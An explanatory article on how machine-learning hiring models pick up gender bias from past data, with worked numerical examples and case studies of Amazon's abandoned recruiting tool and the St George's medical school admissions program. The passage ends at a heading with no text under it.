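# How hiring models learn gender bias from past data, and whether removing gender from the data prevents it

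## What a hiring model learns from

A hiring model is a computer program that scores job applicants using patterns in the records of earlier applicants or employees. Employers use these programs mainly to reduce a large pool of applications to a number that people can read. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of US employers that screen or rank applicants with algorithms at over 90 percent. Where most earlier employees were men, or where earlier recruiters judged women more harshly, a model can learn that pattern and apply it to new applicants. The best-known example is a recruiting tool that Amazon started building in 2014 and had abandoned by early 2017. The obvious remedy is to withhold gender from the model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Whether this works depends on what other data the model learns from.

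*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) divides hiring into sourcing (finding candidates), screening (narrowing them down), selection (interviews and offers) and evaluation (managing the people who got the job). Evaluation produces the performance and turnover records that later screening models learn from.

### From a résumé to a recommendation

Suppose a software company receives a résumé containing the words "Java", "managed" and "softball". A program first breaks the text into features, the pieces of input the model uses to compute its score. In the simplest design, each feature is a word, with the value 1 if the résumé contains it and 0 if it doesn't, so the features for these three words each have the value 1.

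Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how far the feature pushes the score up or down. The programmers do not choose the weights or tell the computer in advance which details matter. They collect old résumés and label each one with the outcome the model is to predict, such as 1 if the company hired the person and 0 if it did not. The training procedure starts from arbitrary weights, scores the old résumés, compares the scores with the labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this until further shifts no longer reduce the error. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, described this process as learning by example.

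Say that training has produced a weight of 0.9 for "Java", 0.5 for "managed" and −0.6 for "softball", plus a constant of −1.0 that goes into every applicant's total. The model adds these up and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1 with a standard formula, the logistic function:

$$z = -1.0 + 0.9 + 0.5 - 0.6 = -0.2, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} \approx 0.45$$

A cut-off turns the score into a recommendation. With a cut-off of 0.5, this applicant fails. Without "softball" on the résumé, the sum would rise to 0.4 and the score to about 0.60, and the applicant would pass. Softball has nothing to do with programming. Its weight is negative because, in this invented record, applicants who mentioned it got the job less often than otherwise similar applicants who didn't.

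Larger neural networks have millions of weights or more, and no single weight belongs to a word, but training on labels still works by shrinking the gap between output and label. (A general-purpose language model can also score a résumé without any training on hiring outcomes. Whatever associations it has then come from its general training.)

The vendor pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained, ran a system of this kind that used games instead of résumés. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, and the features described how they played. For each position, the positive examples were at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role, and the negative examples were random profiles from the vendor's database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the standard cut-off was 0.5, though some clients preferred three or five bands. On average, the models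 recommended 58 percent of applicants. For the rest, the model's decision was probably final, because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, far too many to review by hand.

### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The Stanford MS&E 125 course book *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability as protected attributes in the United States, and adds that the exact list depends on the statute.

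A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. A first name can be a proxy for gender, and so can softball, which more women than men play in the United States. Fabris and colleagues note that résumés and video interviews contain many proxies, such as the pitch and tone of a voice for gender and the languages on a résumé for a migration background. A model's inputs can therefore contain considerable evidence about an applicant's gender even when gender is not one of them.

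Proxies are harder to judge when they also predict something the employer has reason to care about. Barocas and Selbst give the example of Evolv, whose software estimated how soon employees would quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Because American neighborhoods are racially segregated, distance can also track race, and Evolv dropped it. Other companies kept using it for the same purpose. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strongly a relevant feature must track a protected group before it becomes worrisome, or how relevant it must be to justify keeping it.

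### Measuring the gap between groups

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom a tool recommends or an employer advances. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which tells auditors how to test hiring software in the city, includes a worked example. A tool selects 667 of 1,390 men, or 48.0 percent, and 555 of 1,181 women, or 47.0 percent:

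$$\text{impact ratio for women} = \frac{555/1181}{667/1390} \approx 0.979$$

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, US federal guidance from 1978, treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a warning sign. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) applies this four-fifths rule to "any race, sex, or ethnic group". In the New York example, the ratio would fall just below 0.8 if the tool selected 453 women instead of 555. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and the proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Researchers still commonly use the ratio.

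For tools that produce only a score, with no cut-off, the New York rule instead uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In its example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", 54.3 percent of men and 44.7 percent of women scored above the median, a ratio of 0.82.

An impact ratio alone can mislead when the pool is small. If a tool selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance often produces a gap that size. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count a disparity as adverse impact only if it also passes a test of statistical significance, which a gap due to chance alone would pass about one time in twenty.

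Whether adverse impact shows up also depends on which applications are pooled. Across all the pymetrics applications, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a comfortable ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about a tenth of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, which averaging over many jobs had hidden.

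### Two meanings of "bias"

People who argue about whether hiring models are biased often mean different things by "bias". Some mean a statistical skew, where the model's output differs between groups or its errors tend in one direction. Others mean an unfair disadvantage, and identifying one requires a judgment about how the employer should treat people.

A gender skew in a model's recommendations isn't necessarily unfair. A warehouse hiring model that favors people with forklift licenses will recommend more men if more men hold them, and whether that is unfair depends largely on whether the job involves driving a forklift. A model that picked the best-qualified men but picked women at random would be unfair even if it selected the same proportion of each, which would give it an impact ratio of exactly 1.

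Professional standards differ in a similar way. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) notes that the American Psychological Association's principles for personnel tests focus on predictive bias, meaning that a test systematically over- or under-predicts for some group. Those principles explicitly reject the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes. The four-fifths rule, by contrast, is based on outcomes, so a test could meet the psychologists' principles but fail the rule. An employer whose test fails can still defend it by showing that it is valid and necessary for the business.

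### Few women in the record, or women judged more harshly

People often confuse two problems in training data, numerical imbalance and biased labels. Numerical imbalance means that one group appears more often than another in the data, whether or not anyone treated either group unfairly. A biased label is a recorded outcome that results partly from unequal treatment.

Two invented companies show the difference between imbalanced data and biased labels. At the first, 900 men and 100 women apply, all about equally qualified, and the company hires 90 men and 10 women. The data is heavily imbalanced, but the company hired one in ten applicants from each group, so there is no sign that the labels are biased. At the second, 500 men and 500 women apply, again about equally qualified, and the company hires 75 men and 25 women. The applicants are balanced, but the company hired men at three times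 the rate of women, so the labels are biased. Men make up a larger share of new hires at the first company (90 percent against 75), so someone judging by that share alone would pick the wrong company as the one with biased labels.

A model trained on biased labels learns the bias because the computer, as Barocas and Selbst put it, "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth." If managers underrated women, the model learns to predict that women, or people with features common among women, will perform less well. Numerical imbalance biases a model by giving it too few examples of one group. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer whose few productive older employees have different credentials from its many productive younger ones. A model trained on these employees will mostly learn to value the younger employees' credentials, even if every appraisal was honest.

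Adding records of the underrepresented group can help with imbalance, but it won't fix biased labels if the same managers supply the labels for the new records. Imbalance is also easier to detect, since a simple count reveals it. Showing that a label is biased takes independent evidence of how good the candidates were, which employers rarely have.

Real records often have both biased labels and few women, and one problem can cause the other. If an employer turned women away for years, its hiring decisions are biased labels, and its staff records include few women as a result.

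### What the label measures

Employers want a model that finds good employees, but no database directly records how good an employee is, so someone has to choose a recorded outcome as a substitute. Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of screening software in April 2019 and found that they generally left this choice to their clients.

The most direct label is the past hiring decision. It records what recruiters did, so a model that predicts it well imitates those recruiters well. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges. A model trained on that employer's decisions may learn to reject these graduates too.

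Interview results measure the impression a candidate made on an interviewer, and they exist only for people who got as far as an interview. Fabris and colleagues cite research in which women who come across as competent and self-confident are penalized for seeming less warm than women are stereotypically expected to be. They also warn that recruiters' ratings of "cultural fit" can help keep a workforce uniform.

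Job performance seems closer to what an employer wants to predict, but the term covers several different things. A performance review records a supervisor's opinion, and Fabris and colleagues report that stereotypes about competence can lower the ratings of women and Black employees. Sales figures depend less on opinion but also reflect which customers an employee was given. Retention measures how long people stayed, which depends partly on how the company treated them. Raghavan and colleagues stress that, whichever label is used, the employer has no data on how the people it turned down would have performed.

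The last option is to train the model on resemblance to current staff. Current employees serve as positive examples and a general pool of people as negative ones, as at pymetrics. This label doesn't directly measure merit, and it can introduce gender bias simply because one gender outnumbers the other. At the first company above, men and women had equal chances, but 90 percent of the new hires were men. A model trained to distinguish those hires from a mixed pool of outsiders can therefore learn to favor men. Eight of the 18 vendors built assessments from data on their clients' past and current employees, and Raghavan and colleagues observe that this inherently tilts the search toward people like those already there.

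They are reluctant to blame the vendors because no one can define an objective measure of a good employee. Defenders of the software add that subjective reviews, unbalanced samples and a preference for "fit" are at least as common when people do the hiring.

### The kinds of evidence

Vendors and employers mostly keep their models and data private, so outsiders rely on several kinds of partial evidence about gender in hiring models.

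Case reports describe what happened in a particular organization. They can establish that a problem occurred, and sometimes how, but not how common it is. Researchers can use theory to work out what a model must do under stated assumptions about the data, and whether deleting gender can change that, but not how large the effect is in practice. Controlled experiments are the best source on cause and effect. Researchers train models on data that they have altered in one respect and see what changes, though the data are often simpler than an employer's.

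A paired-résumé audit submits applications that are identical except for a signal of gender or race, usually the name. It shows whether that signal changes the result, but not why. It also cannot measure the effects of other differences between men's and women's real résumés, because it holds them constant.

Field studies use records of real hiring and can show whom a tool recommended and sometimes whom the employer hired. The main obstacle is getting access to these records, and even then they can be incomplete. In the pymetrics data, for example, 52 percent of applicants have no recorded gender. Legal records show what regulators and courts have demanded of employers and what plaintiffs have alleged. An allegation is weak evidence about how a model behaves, but a lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents that no researcher could obtain.

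## Two case reports: Amazon's recruiting tool and a London medical school's admissions program

Almost everything publicly known about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, October 10, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. A much older case is better documented, and an official inquiry examined it. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview, and the program marked down women and people with non-European names. The program screened applicants as a hiring tool would, although they were applying to study rather than to work.

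### What Amazon built

In 2014 Amazon set up a team in its Edinburgh engineering hub to build the tool, and the team grew to about a dozen people. The company was about to hire heavily. Dastin reports that its headcount more than tripled between June 2015 and the time of the story, to 575,700. One source said Amazon wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the best five, whom the company would then hire. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products.

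The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognize some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Dastin does not report what kind of model the team used, but if each was a simple model with one weight per word, as described earlier, it would have had about 50,000 weights. The models learned from résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years.

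By 2015 Amazon had realized that its scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models lowered the score of a résumé that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". A model can learn to do this without anyone intending it if résumés with that word had worse outcomes in the training data. The models also downgraded graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They gave little weight to programming skills that most technical applicants listed, but raised the score for verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

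Amazon edited the programs to treat these particular terms neutrally. The sources told Dastin that the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways, since other words can also indicate gender. Executives eventually lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

The Amazon case is only limited evidence that removing gender from a model fails. Dastin does not report that the models ever had a field for gender or that anyone removed one. The team neutralized a few terms, and the sources' worry about the remaining ones was a reasonable prediction. The closest thing to an observed remaining proxy for gender is the preference for "executed" and "captured", but it is unclear whether the team noticed that before or after the edits. If Amazon ever measured how the edited models treated women, it has not released the results.

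### How well supported the claims are

Dastin had five sources, but he does not attribute every detail to all of them. He attributes the star ratings to "some of the people" and the verbs to a single person. He states the explanation for the bias, that most of the résumés came from men, without citing a source. He also does not say what jobs the sources held, so a reader cannot tell whether the person who mentioned the verbs had looked at the models' weights or had heard about the verbs from a colleague.

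Amazon mostly did not deny the account. The company declined to comment on the technical problems and said only that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", without elaborating. Dastin's sources told him that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires, which Amazon did not dispute, but had never relied on the rankings alone.

Both statements could be true if "evaluate" has a narrow meaning. Part of the team's goal was software that would search the web for people worth recruiting, rather than screen applicants. A recruiter who consulted a list of suggested names might not count as having evaluated anyone. This is one possible reading of a one-sentence statement, and it leaves open what happened to the people on the lists or missing from them. Nobody has shown whether any woman lost a job because of this tool, and a woman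 ranked too low for a recruiter to notice would have had no way of finding out.

The sources also gave a second reason for the closure. Because of problems with the underlying data, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results were almost random. This is compatible with a systematic preference for men, because a score can be nearly useless as a guide to ability and still drop every time the word "women's" appears.

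The design may explain the poor results. Splitting the records among 500 models left each model with only part of them, and with 50,000 terms to weigh, chance patterns in a small sample are easily mistaken for real ones. This is a guess, because Dastin's sources blamed the data only in general terms. It's also unclear how much the poor results and the gender bias each contributed to the decision to stop. Amazon might well have kept the tool longer, despite the bias, if it had reliably found good engineers.

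### What Amazon never published

The most important gap is that Dastin reports which résumés the models learned from but not how they were labeled for training. The team might have used past hiring decisions, later job performance or mere resemblance to the people Amazon already employed, and the explanation of the bias depends on which. If the models compared successful applicants with unsuccessful ones, a shortage of women would not be enough to produce a penalty, and one would have to look for biased decisions or chance patterns among the few women in the data. If they compared Amazon's staff with a general pool of people, the shortage could be enough.

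The low weight on programming skills weakly suggests that the tool learned by comparing hired applicants with rejected ones. Nearly every applicant for a software job lists programming languages, so they would not help separate those two groups, but they would be very useful for distinguishing Amazon's engineers from the general public. However, text-processing software often discounts common words by design, which could also explain the low weight.

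The size of the penalty is also unreported, so the word "women's" might have lowered a candidate's rating by a tenth of a star or by two stars. Amazon released no error rates and no selection rates for men and women, so nobody outside the company can calculate an impact ratio. At the time of the story, it did not disclose the gender breakdown of its technical workforce, which rules out even a rough comparison with its existing employees. Dastin links the problem to technical posts but does not say how many of the 500 models had it.

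### How retellings changed the story

Errors appeared in accounts of the case within two days of the Reuters story. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), wrote that Amazon dropped the project a year after starting it, but Dastin's dates put more than a year between the discovery of the bias and the end of the team. Goodman, an ACLU attorney whom Dastin had quoted in his story, also wrote that the software learned from the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers. That would supply the missing label, but Dastin reported that the software learned from résumés submitted to the company, which would include those of people Amazon turned down. Goodman may have been right about the training data, but the Reuters story does not support her claim.

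The most common mistake in accounts of Amazon's tool is to describe an experiment as a working hiring system. The trade-press item *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, from People Matters, describes the tool as "rejecting women candidates", but Dastin reported lower scores and no rejections. The title of Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* implies three years of regular use. The sources described three years of trying to build a usable tool, during which recruiters looked at some of the output. Some accounts add that the shortlists were all male, which Dastin did not report.

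Amazon's 500 models covered different jobs and places. *Automating Discrimination*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, makes a smaller error by describing them as 500 attempts. That wording implies that Amazon's engineers tried to fix the problem hundreds of times and failed, which would be strong evidence that it has no fix.

### Amazon's later screening tools

In 2018, one of Dastin's sources said Amazon still used a "much-watered down version" of the engine for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

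In late 2022 the news site Recode obtained a leaked internal Amazon paper from 2021 about a later tool, Automated Applicant Evaluation. According to a summary of Recode's reporting in ERE (2022), a trade publication for recruiters, the tool compared applications with the résumés of current employees who performed well. It moved applicants whose applications resembled those résumés straight to an interview, without a human recruiter. It covered certain corporate and warehouse jobs.

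This is training on current staff, or something close to it, and carries the same risk of gender skew. According to the internal paper, however, the model was "not evidencing adverse impact", and its precision was comparable to that of manual screening. Precision normally means the share of a tool's picks that are right, but ERE does not report what Amazon counted as right. If the standard was agreement with recruiters, good precision would mean that the model imitated them well.

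The claim about adverse impact deserves some weight because Amazon's staff wrote it for colleagues, not the public. But ERE gives no ratio, number of applicants or breakdown by job. A breakdown matters because, as the pymetrics records showed, an acceptable average over many jobs can hide adverse impact in some of them. The breakdown would be most useful for an engineering job where most good performers are men.

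In its current account of AI in its recruitment, Amazon openly describes a tool of this general kind, software that "evaluates how well candidates fit specific roles" when it first screens their applications. In 2018, the company denied that recruiters used the earlier tool to evaluate candidates. The newer software also suggests other openings to applicants, for example when the job they wanted is already filled.

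The account's one performance figure is that candidates who reach an interview through the matching technology are 24 percent more likely to get a positive outcome from their first round of interviews than candidates whom Amazon evaluated without it. For example, if 25 of every 100 interviewees passed without the technology, 31 would pass with it. This is encouraging about the people who got an interview, although Amazon does not explain how it chose the comparison group or whether the interviewers knew about the rating. The figure does not cover people whom the tool ranked too low to be interviewed, so a screening tool could raise the pass rate and still leave out most of the qualified women.

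On fairness, Amazon writes that every AI system it develops undergoes "regular and rigorous testing", but it gives no results by gender. It also promises to be open with candidates about when and how it uses AI, which would be a change from the first tool.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has started selling hiring software to other employers. On April 29, 2026, it launched Amazon Connect Talent, an AI agent product for large-scale recruitment, according to 李 (2026) in *在数十亿个Agent运行之前，亚马逊先让Agent学会了管库存和招人*, published by the Chinese trade outlet DoNews. A gender skew in such a product could affect applicants at many companies at once.

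### The program at St George's

Geoffrey Franglen, the medical school's vice-dean, wrote its program and also assessed applications himself. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he began writing it in the 1970s, mainly to save time. Human assessors were inconsistent, and he also hoped a program would apply the same rules to every applicant.

*A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes how Franglen developed the admissions program. He analyzed how the staff chose candidates, wrote rules that reproduced their choices and kept modifying the program until its results matched theirs. Training a modern hiring model involves much the same steps (score the old cases, compare the results with the human decisions, adjust), but Franglen made the adjustments by hand. By 1979 the program's scores had a 90 to 95 percent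 correlation with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

The program took its information from the standard national application form, which did not ask about race. It classified applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" based on their surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum, drawing on the later inquiry, reports a penalty of up to 15 points for having a non-European name and an average penalty of three points for being a woman.

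Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in late 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), he recalls passing the open door of an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier saw questions about gender and ethnicity on the screen and asked Evans to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, and higher scores were worse. Evans told him that the first version would get an interview and the second would not.

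Collier's test was a paired-résumé audit with a single pair. He changed gender and race together, so the test alone cannot separate their effects, though Evans told him that the program weighed race much more heavily. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports, so the two accounts agree well. The exact match may be partly luck, because the penalty for women was only an average and Collier wrote his account more than thirty years later.

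The next day Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission investigated and published its findings in a 23-page report, *Medical school admissions* (1988). Four days after publication, a minister told Parliament that the school had accepted that the allegations were proven and had revised its procedures, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). The school also scrapped the program, and three applicants it had previously rejected received offers. The commission could have served the school with a formal notice but chose not to.

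### How many applicants it affected

Lowry and Macpherson report that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin. Younge's article *Figure it out* (Times Higher Education, 1995) applies the same number only to non-white applicants, and to a single year, so it is uncertain whether the 60 includes any white women.

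Describing the 60 as 3 percent of applicants understates the effect, because the school interviewed only about a quarter of those who applied, or roughly 500 people. The 60 lost interviews equal 12 percent of that number. About 70 percent of interviewees received an offer, so if the excluded applicants had done as well as the others, they would have received around 40 offers a year.

Most of the available evidence from St George's concerns race. The penalty for a non-European name was about five times the average penalty for being a woman, and the Commission for Racial Equality carried out the inquiry. Collier and Burke had also sent a copy of their letter to the Equal Opportunities Commission, which dealt with sex discrimination. The finding that the program marked women down is solid, but it remains unclear how many women lost an interview because of it.

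The school's student body gave little sign of a problem. Lowry and Macpherson note that 12 percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that many of the applicants whom the program marked down later got good exam grades and entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their leftover places. Among non-white entrants, 37 percent came in this way, compared with 11 percent of white entrants. Anyone who checked for bias by counting students would have missed it, because the program disadvantaged applicants at an earlier stage and some of them still got in through clearing.

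When an MP asked for a wider inquiry into discrimination in higher education, the minister replied that there was no general evidence of discrimination against women, who made up almost half of enrolments. That may have been true, but enrolment figures could not establish it. The St George's case had just shown that such figures could fail to reveal racial discrimination.

### Did the program copy the bias or add to it?

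Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". This is plausible given how Franglen built it. According to IEEE Spectrum, when an internal review questioned the rules on names and birthplaces, he replied that they came from data on previous admissions and would have only a small effect.

The program's match with the selectors is weaker support for the claim than it looks. Lowry and Macpherson call the 90 to 95 percent a correlation, while IEEE Spectrum describes it as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed, which is a different measure. If it was the share of cases, then even at 95 percent the program and the selectors would have disagreed about 100 of 2,000 applications, more than the 60 people who may have been denied an interview because of the bias. A program could match the selectors that closely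 and still treat women noticeably more harshly, or more leniently, than they did. The figure shows that Franglen imitated the panel's decisions well overall, but not whether he reproduced the panel's bias at its original strength.

The program did change who was responsible for the bias. Lowry and Macpherson report that many staff did not know what was in it and that those who knew failed to report the bias. In Collier's harsher account, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. He writes that when Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential, partly so that Collier would not hear of them. Younge reports that the school defended itself by saying it had not known about the racial element and nobody had raised it during reviews. That defense is hard to reconcile with the memo Collier describes, at least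 in the case of Evans's manager.

The commission recommended that everyone involved in selection be responsible for finding out what such a program contains, and that no one person have sole charge of any stage. It also recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form. Leaving race off the form had not prevented discrimination, because names and birthplaces were enough to infer race. It had also made discrimination harder to detect, because nobody could compare the proportion of minority applicants with the proportion admitted. The national admissions bodies began recording applicants' race in 1990.

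Gender was different because the St George's program used it directly. Deleting that entry would presumably have removed the penalty for women, since the program's rules were written by hand and would not have adjusted to use other information as a substitute for gender. A model that learns its own weights might adjust in that way, so the St George's program is a poor guide to whether deletion would have worked at Amazon.

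### Why so few cases come to light

Outsiders learned about the Amazon tool because five people talked to a reporter. They learned about the St George's program because Collier happened to walk past an open door, years after Evans had learned of the bias. Because these cases came to light by chance, the number of known cases can't be used to estimate how many hiring tools have a similar problem.

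Applicants can't easily uncover a biased hiring program themselves. Critics of hiring software, including Goodman, told Dastin that suing over it could be exceedingly difficult because candidates might never know that an employer had used it. The known cases may also be unusual, since journalists and regulators have more reason to pursue a famous company or a program that blatantly penalizes some applicants. Amazon's engineers found the bias in their tool because they checked its scores for bias, and an employer that never checks has no such findings that could be leaked.

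IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had written its biases into a program, which gave the commission concrete evidence. The case therefore doesn't show that software discriminates more than people do. Collier and Burke had recently published an article accusing several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection, but those schools had no program that anyone could run twice on the same applicant.

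The well-documented St George's case is enough to show that a program can apply the same rules to everyone and still treat people unfairly. Neither case shows what removing gender from the data would change, because neither Amazon nor St George's is known to have compared the same model with and without gender.

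## How an unequal record becomes a score

A model penalizes a word such as "women's" only if the word is rarer among the positive examples than among the negative ones. The Reuters story attributed the bias in Amazon's tool to the fact that most of the résumés came from men, which is an incomplete explanation. A male majority makes the word rare overall, but doesn't guarantee that it is rarer among the positive examples.

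### One word under three training designs

Suppose 800 men and 200 women have applied to a company. The two groups are equally good on average, and whether a résumé contains the word "women's" is unrelated to the applicant's quality. The word appears on 20 percent of the women's résumés and 1 percent of the men's, since some men coach women's teams. That makes 40 women and 8 men, or 4.8 percent of all applicants.

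A very simple kind of model, naive Bayes, considers each word separately. The word's weight is the logarithm of how common it is among the positive examples relative to the negative ones:

$$w = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of positive examples with the word}}{\text{share of negative examples with the word}}\right)$$

If the word is equally common in both sets, the ratio is 1 and the weight is 0. If it is rarer among the positive examples, the weight is negative.

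If hiring is fair, the company hires one in ten men and one in ten women, which is 80 men and 20 women. On average, 0.8 of those men and 4 of those women have the word on their résumés, or 4.8 percent of the 100 hires. Among the 900 people it rejects, 43.2 have the word, which is also 4.8 percent. The word's weight is therefore zero, even though four-fifths of the résumés came from men.

*Biased labels.* The same people apply, but the company hires 90 men and 10 women. Now 2.9 of the 100 hires have the word, compared with 45.1 of the 900 rejected applicants, or 5.0 percent. The word's weight is about −0.55.

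*Training on current staff.* The company hires 80 men and 20 women fairly, but the developer doesn't use the rejected applicants. The developer uses the hires as positive examples and a general pool of people, half of them women, as negative examples, much as pymetrics did. The word appears in 10.5 percent of the pool's résumés. Its weight is about −0.78, a larger penalty than the biased labels produced, even though the hiring was fair.

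| Design | Positive examples with the word | Negative examples with the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair hiring | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0 |
| Biased labels | 2.9% | 5.0% | −0.55 |
| Training on current staff | 4.8% | 10.5% | −0.78 |

These are substantial penalties. If the rest of a résumé would give an applicant a score of exactly 0.5, adding the word lowers it to 0.37 with biased labels and to 0.31 with training on current staff. (Logistic regression, the kind of model in the softball example, would put the two weights at −0.57 and −0.84 if this word were its only feature.)

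Apart from chance, a penalty has to come from either the label or the comparison pool, so the fact that most résumés came from men does not explain it by itself. When a model is trained on current staff, the makeup of the pool matters as much as the makeup of the staff. If the pool had been 80 percent male, like the applicants, the weight would have been zero. With the half-female pool, a hospital whose nurses were 90 percent women would get a weight of about +0.54, and its model would favor the word.

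*Study of the influence of a biased database on the prediction* (2025), which simulates recruitment to test standard algorithms, makes the stronger claim that decisions based on a sample with few women will systematically disadvantage women. The fair-hiring case is a counterexample, at least for a single word and a record large enough for chance to average out.

With fair hiring, an average of 4.8 of the 100 hires have the word, but in a record this small the actual number varies considerably by chance. About one time in eight, it will be two or fewer, giving the word a weight of −0.94 or lower, a harsher penalty than either of the other designs produces on average. About one time in ten, it will be eight or more, giving the word a bonus of at least 0.59. A company with few women in its records can therefore end up with a model that penalizes "women's" by chance alone.

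### Who bears the penalty

The word is an imperfect proxy for gender, so the penalty applies to a minority of women and a few men. In the biased-labels example, the company hired 11.25 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women. A model that predicted those decisions as accurately as possible from this word alone would give applicants with the word a 6.0 percent chance and everyone else a 10.2 percent chance. The 160 women who don't use the word would get the same score as most men, and the 8 men who use it would get the lower score.

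*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a general formula for this, for a paired-résumé audit of a model that estimates a biased label perfectly. The bias in the labels reaches the score in proportion to how far the change on the résumé shifts the probability that the applicant is a man. Here that probability is 0.83 without the word and 0.17 with it:

$$(11.25 - 5.00) \times (0.832 - 0.167) \approx 4.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

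This is the gap between 10.2 and 6.0 percent. More records with the same bias would not close the gap, because the formula already assumes perfect estimation. A résumé with more clues to gender would widen it, up to the full 6.25 points.

The formula's second term represents bias that would remain even if the labels were accurate. This bias can arise if, for example, men and women in the record really did perform differently on average, because clues to gender would then also be clues to performance.

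Researchers can isolate the effect of biased scores by training two models on the same résumés and changing only the scores. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023) describes 24,000 synthetic résumés, each with one score that ignores gender and another that includes a penalty for women. If one model learns from each set of scores, any difference between the models must come from the scores.

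### Why models fit the majority best

A male majority can still harm women by making the model less accurate for them. Training usually minimizes the average error over the whole record, and each group counts toward that average in proportion to its size. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) illustrate this with college admissions in their workshop report, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*. Suppose students in the majority hire tutors, take the SAT several times and report only their best score, while students in the minority don't. The same score then means different things in the two groups. A single model that ignores group membership can't fit both groups, so it fits the majority.

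Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyze the problem for a linear model used for two groups. They note that employers typically apply one screening model to all applicants because US employment law discourages separate ones. The model minimizes a weighted average of the two groups' errors, and the natural weights are the groups' shares of the population.

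Suppose a feature is equally common among men and women, but goes with performance one point higher among men and one point lower among women. With 80 percent men, the average squared error for people with this feature, if the model gives it weight $w$, is

$$E(w) = 0.8\,(w - 1)^2 + 0.2\,(w + 1)^2,$$

which is smallest at $w = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The prediction is then off by 0.4 points for men and 1.6 points for women. Squared, the errors are 0.16 and 2.56, and their weighted average is 0.64. If the model had ignored the feature, the squared error would have been 1 for everybody. Using the feature therefore improves the average while making the predictions for women much worse, and it does this with perfectly honest labels.

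This error doesn't necessarily lower women's scores. Women with the feature get a score 1.6 points too high, and the women who lose out to them are better candidates who lack it. The company might still hire as many women as before and have an impact ratio near 1.

Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. *How big data is unfair*, a 2014 essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, gives the example of software meant to tell real user names from fake ones. A short, common name suggests a real person in one culture, but real names in another may be long and unique. If a tenth of the names come from ethnic minorities, and the software gets half of those wrong and all the others right, its overall error rate is only 5 percent.

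A developer can instead give the two groups equal weight in training. In the example, $w$ then becomes zero. This helps women but makes the model somewhat less accurate for men, and it requires the developer to know the gender of the people in the record. Fallah and colleagues also find that reweighting can't fully make up for missing data. A model trained on few examples can miss the intended balance, raising one group's error while lowering the other's. The researchers advise collecting similar numbers of examples from each group when the two differ greatly.

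### Rare features get smaller weights

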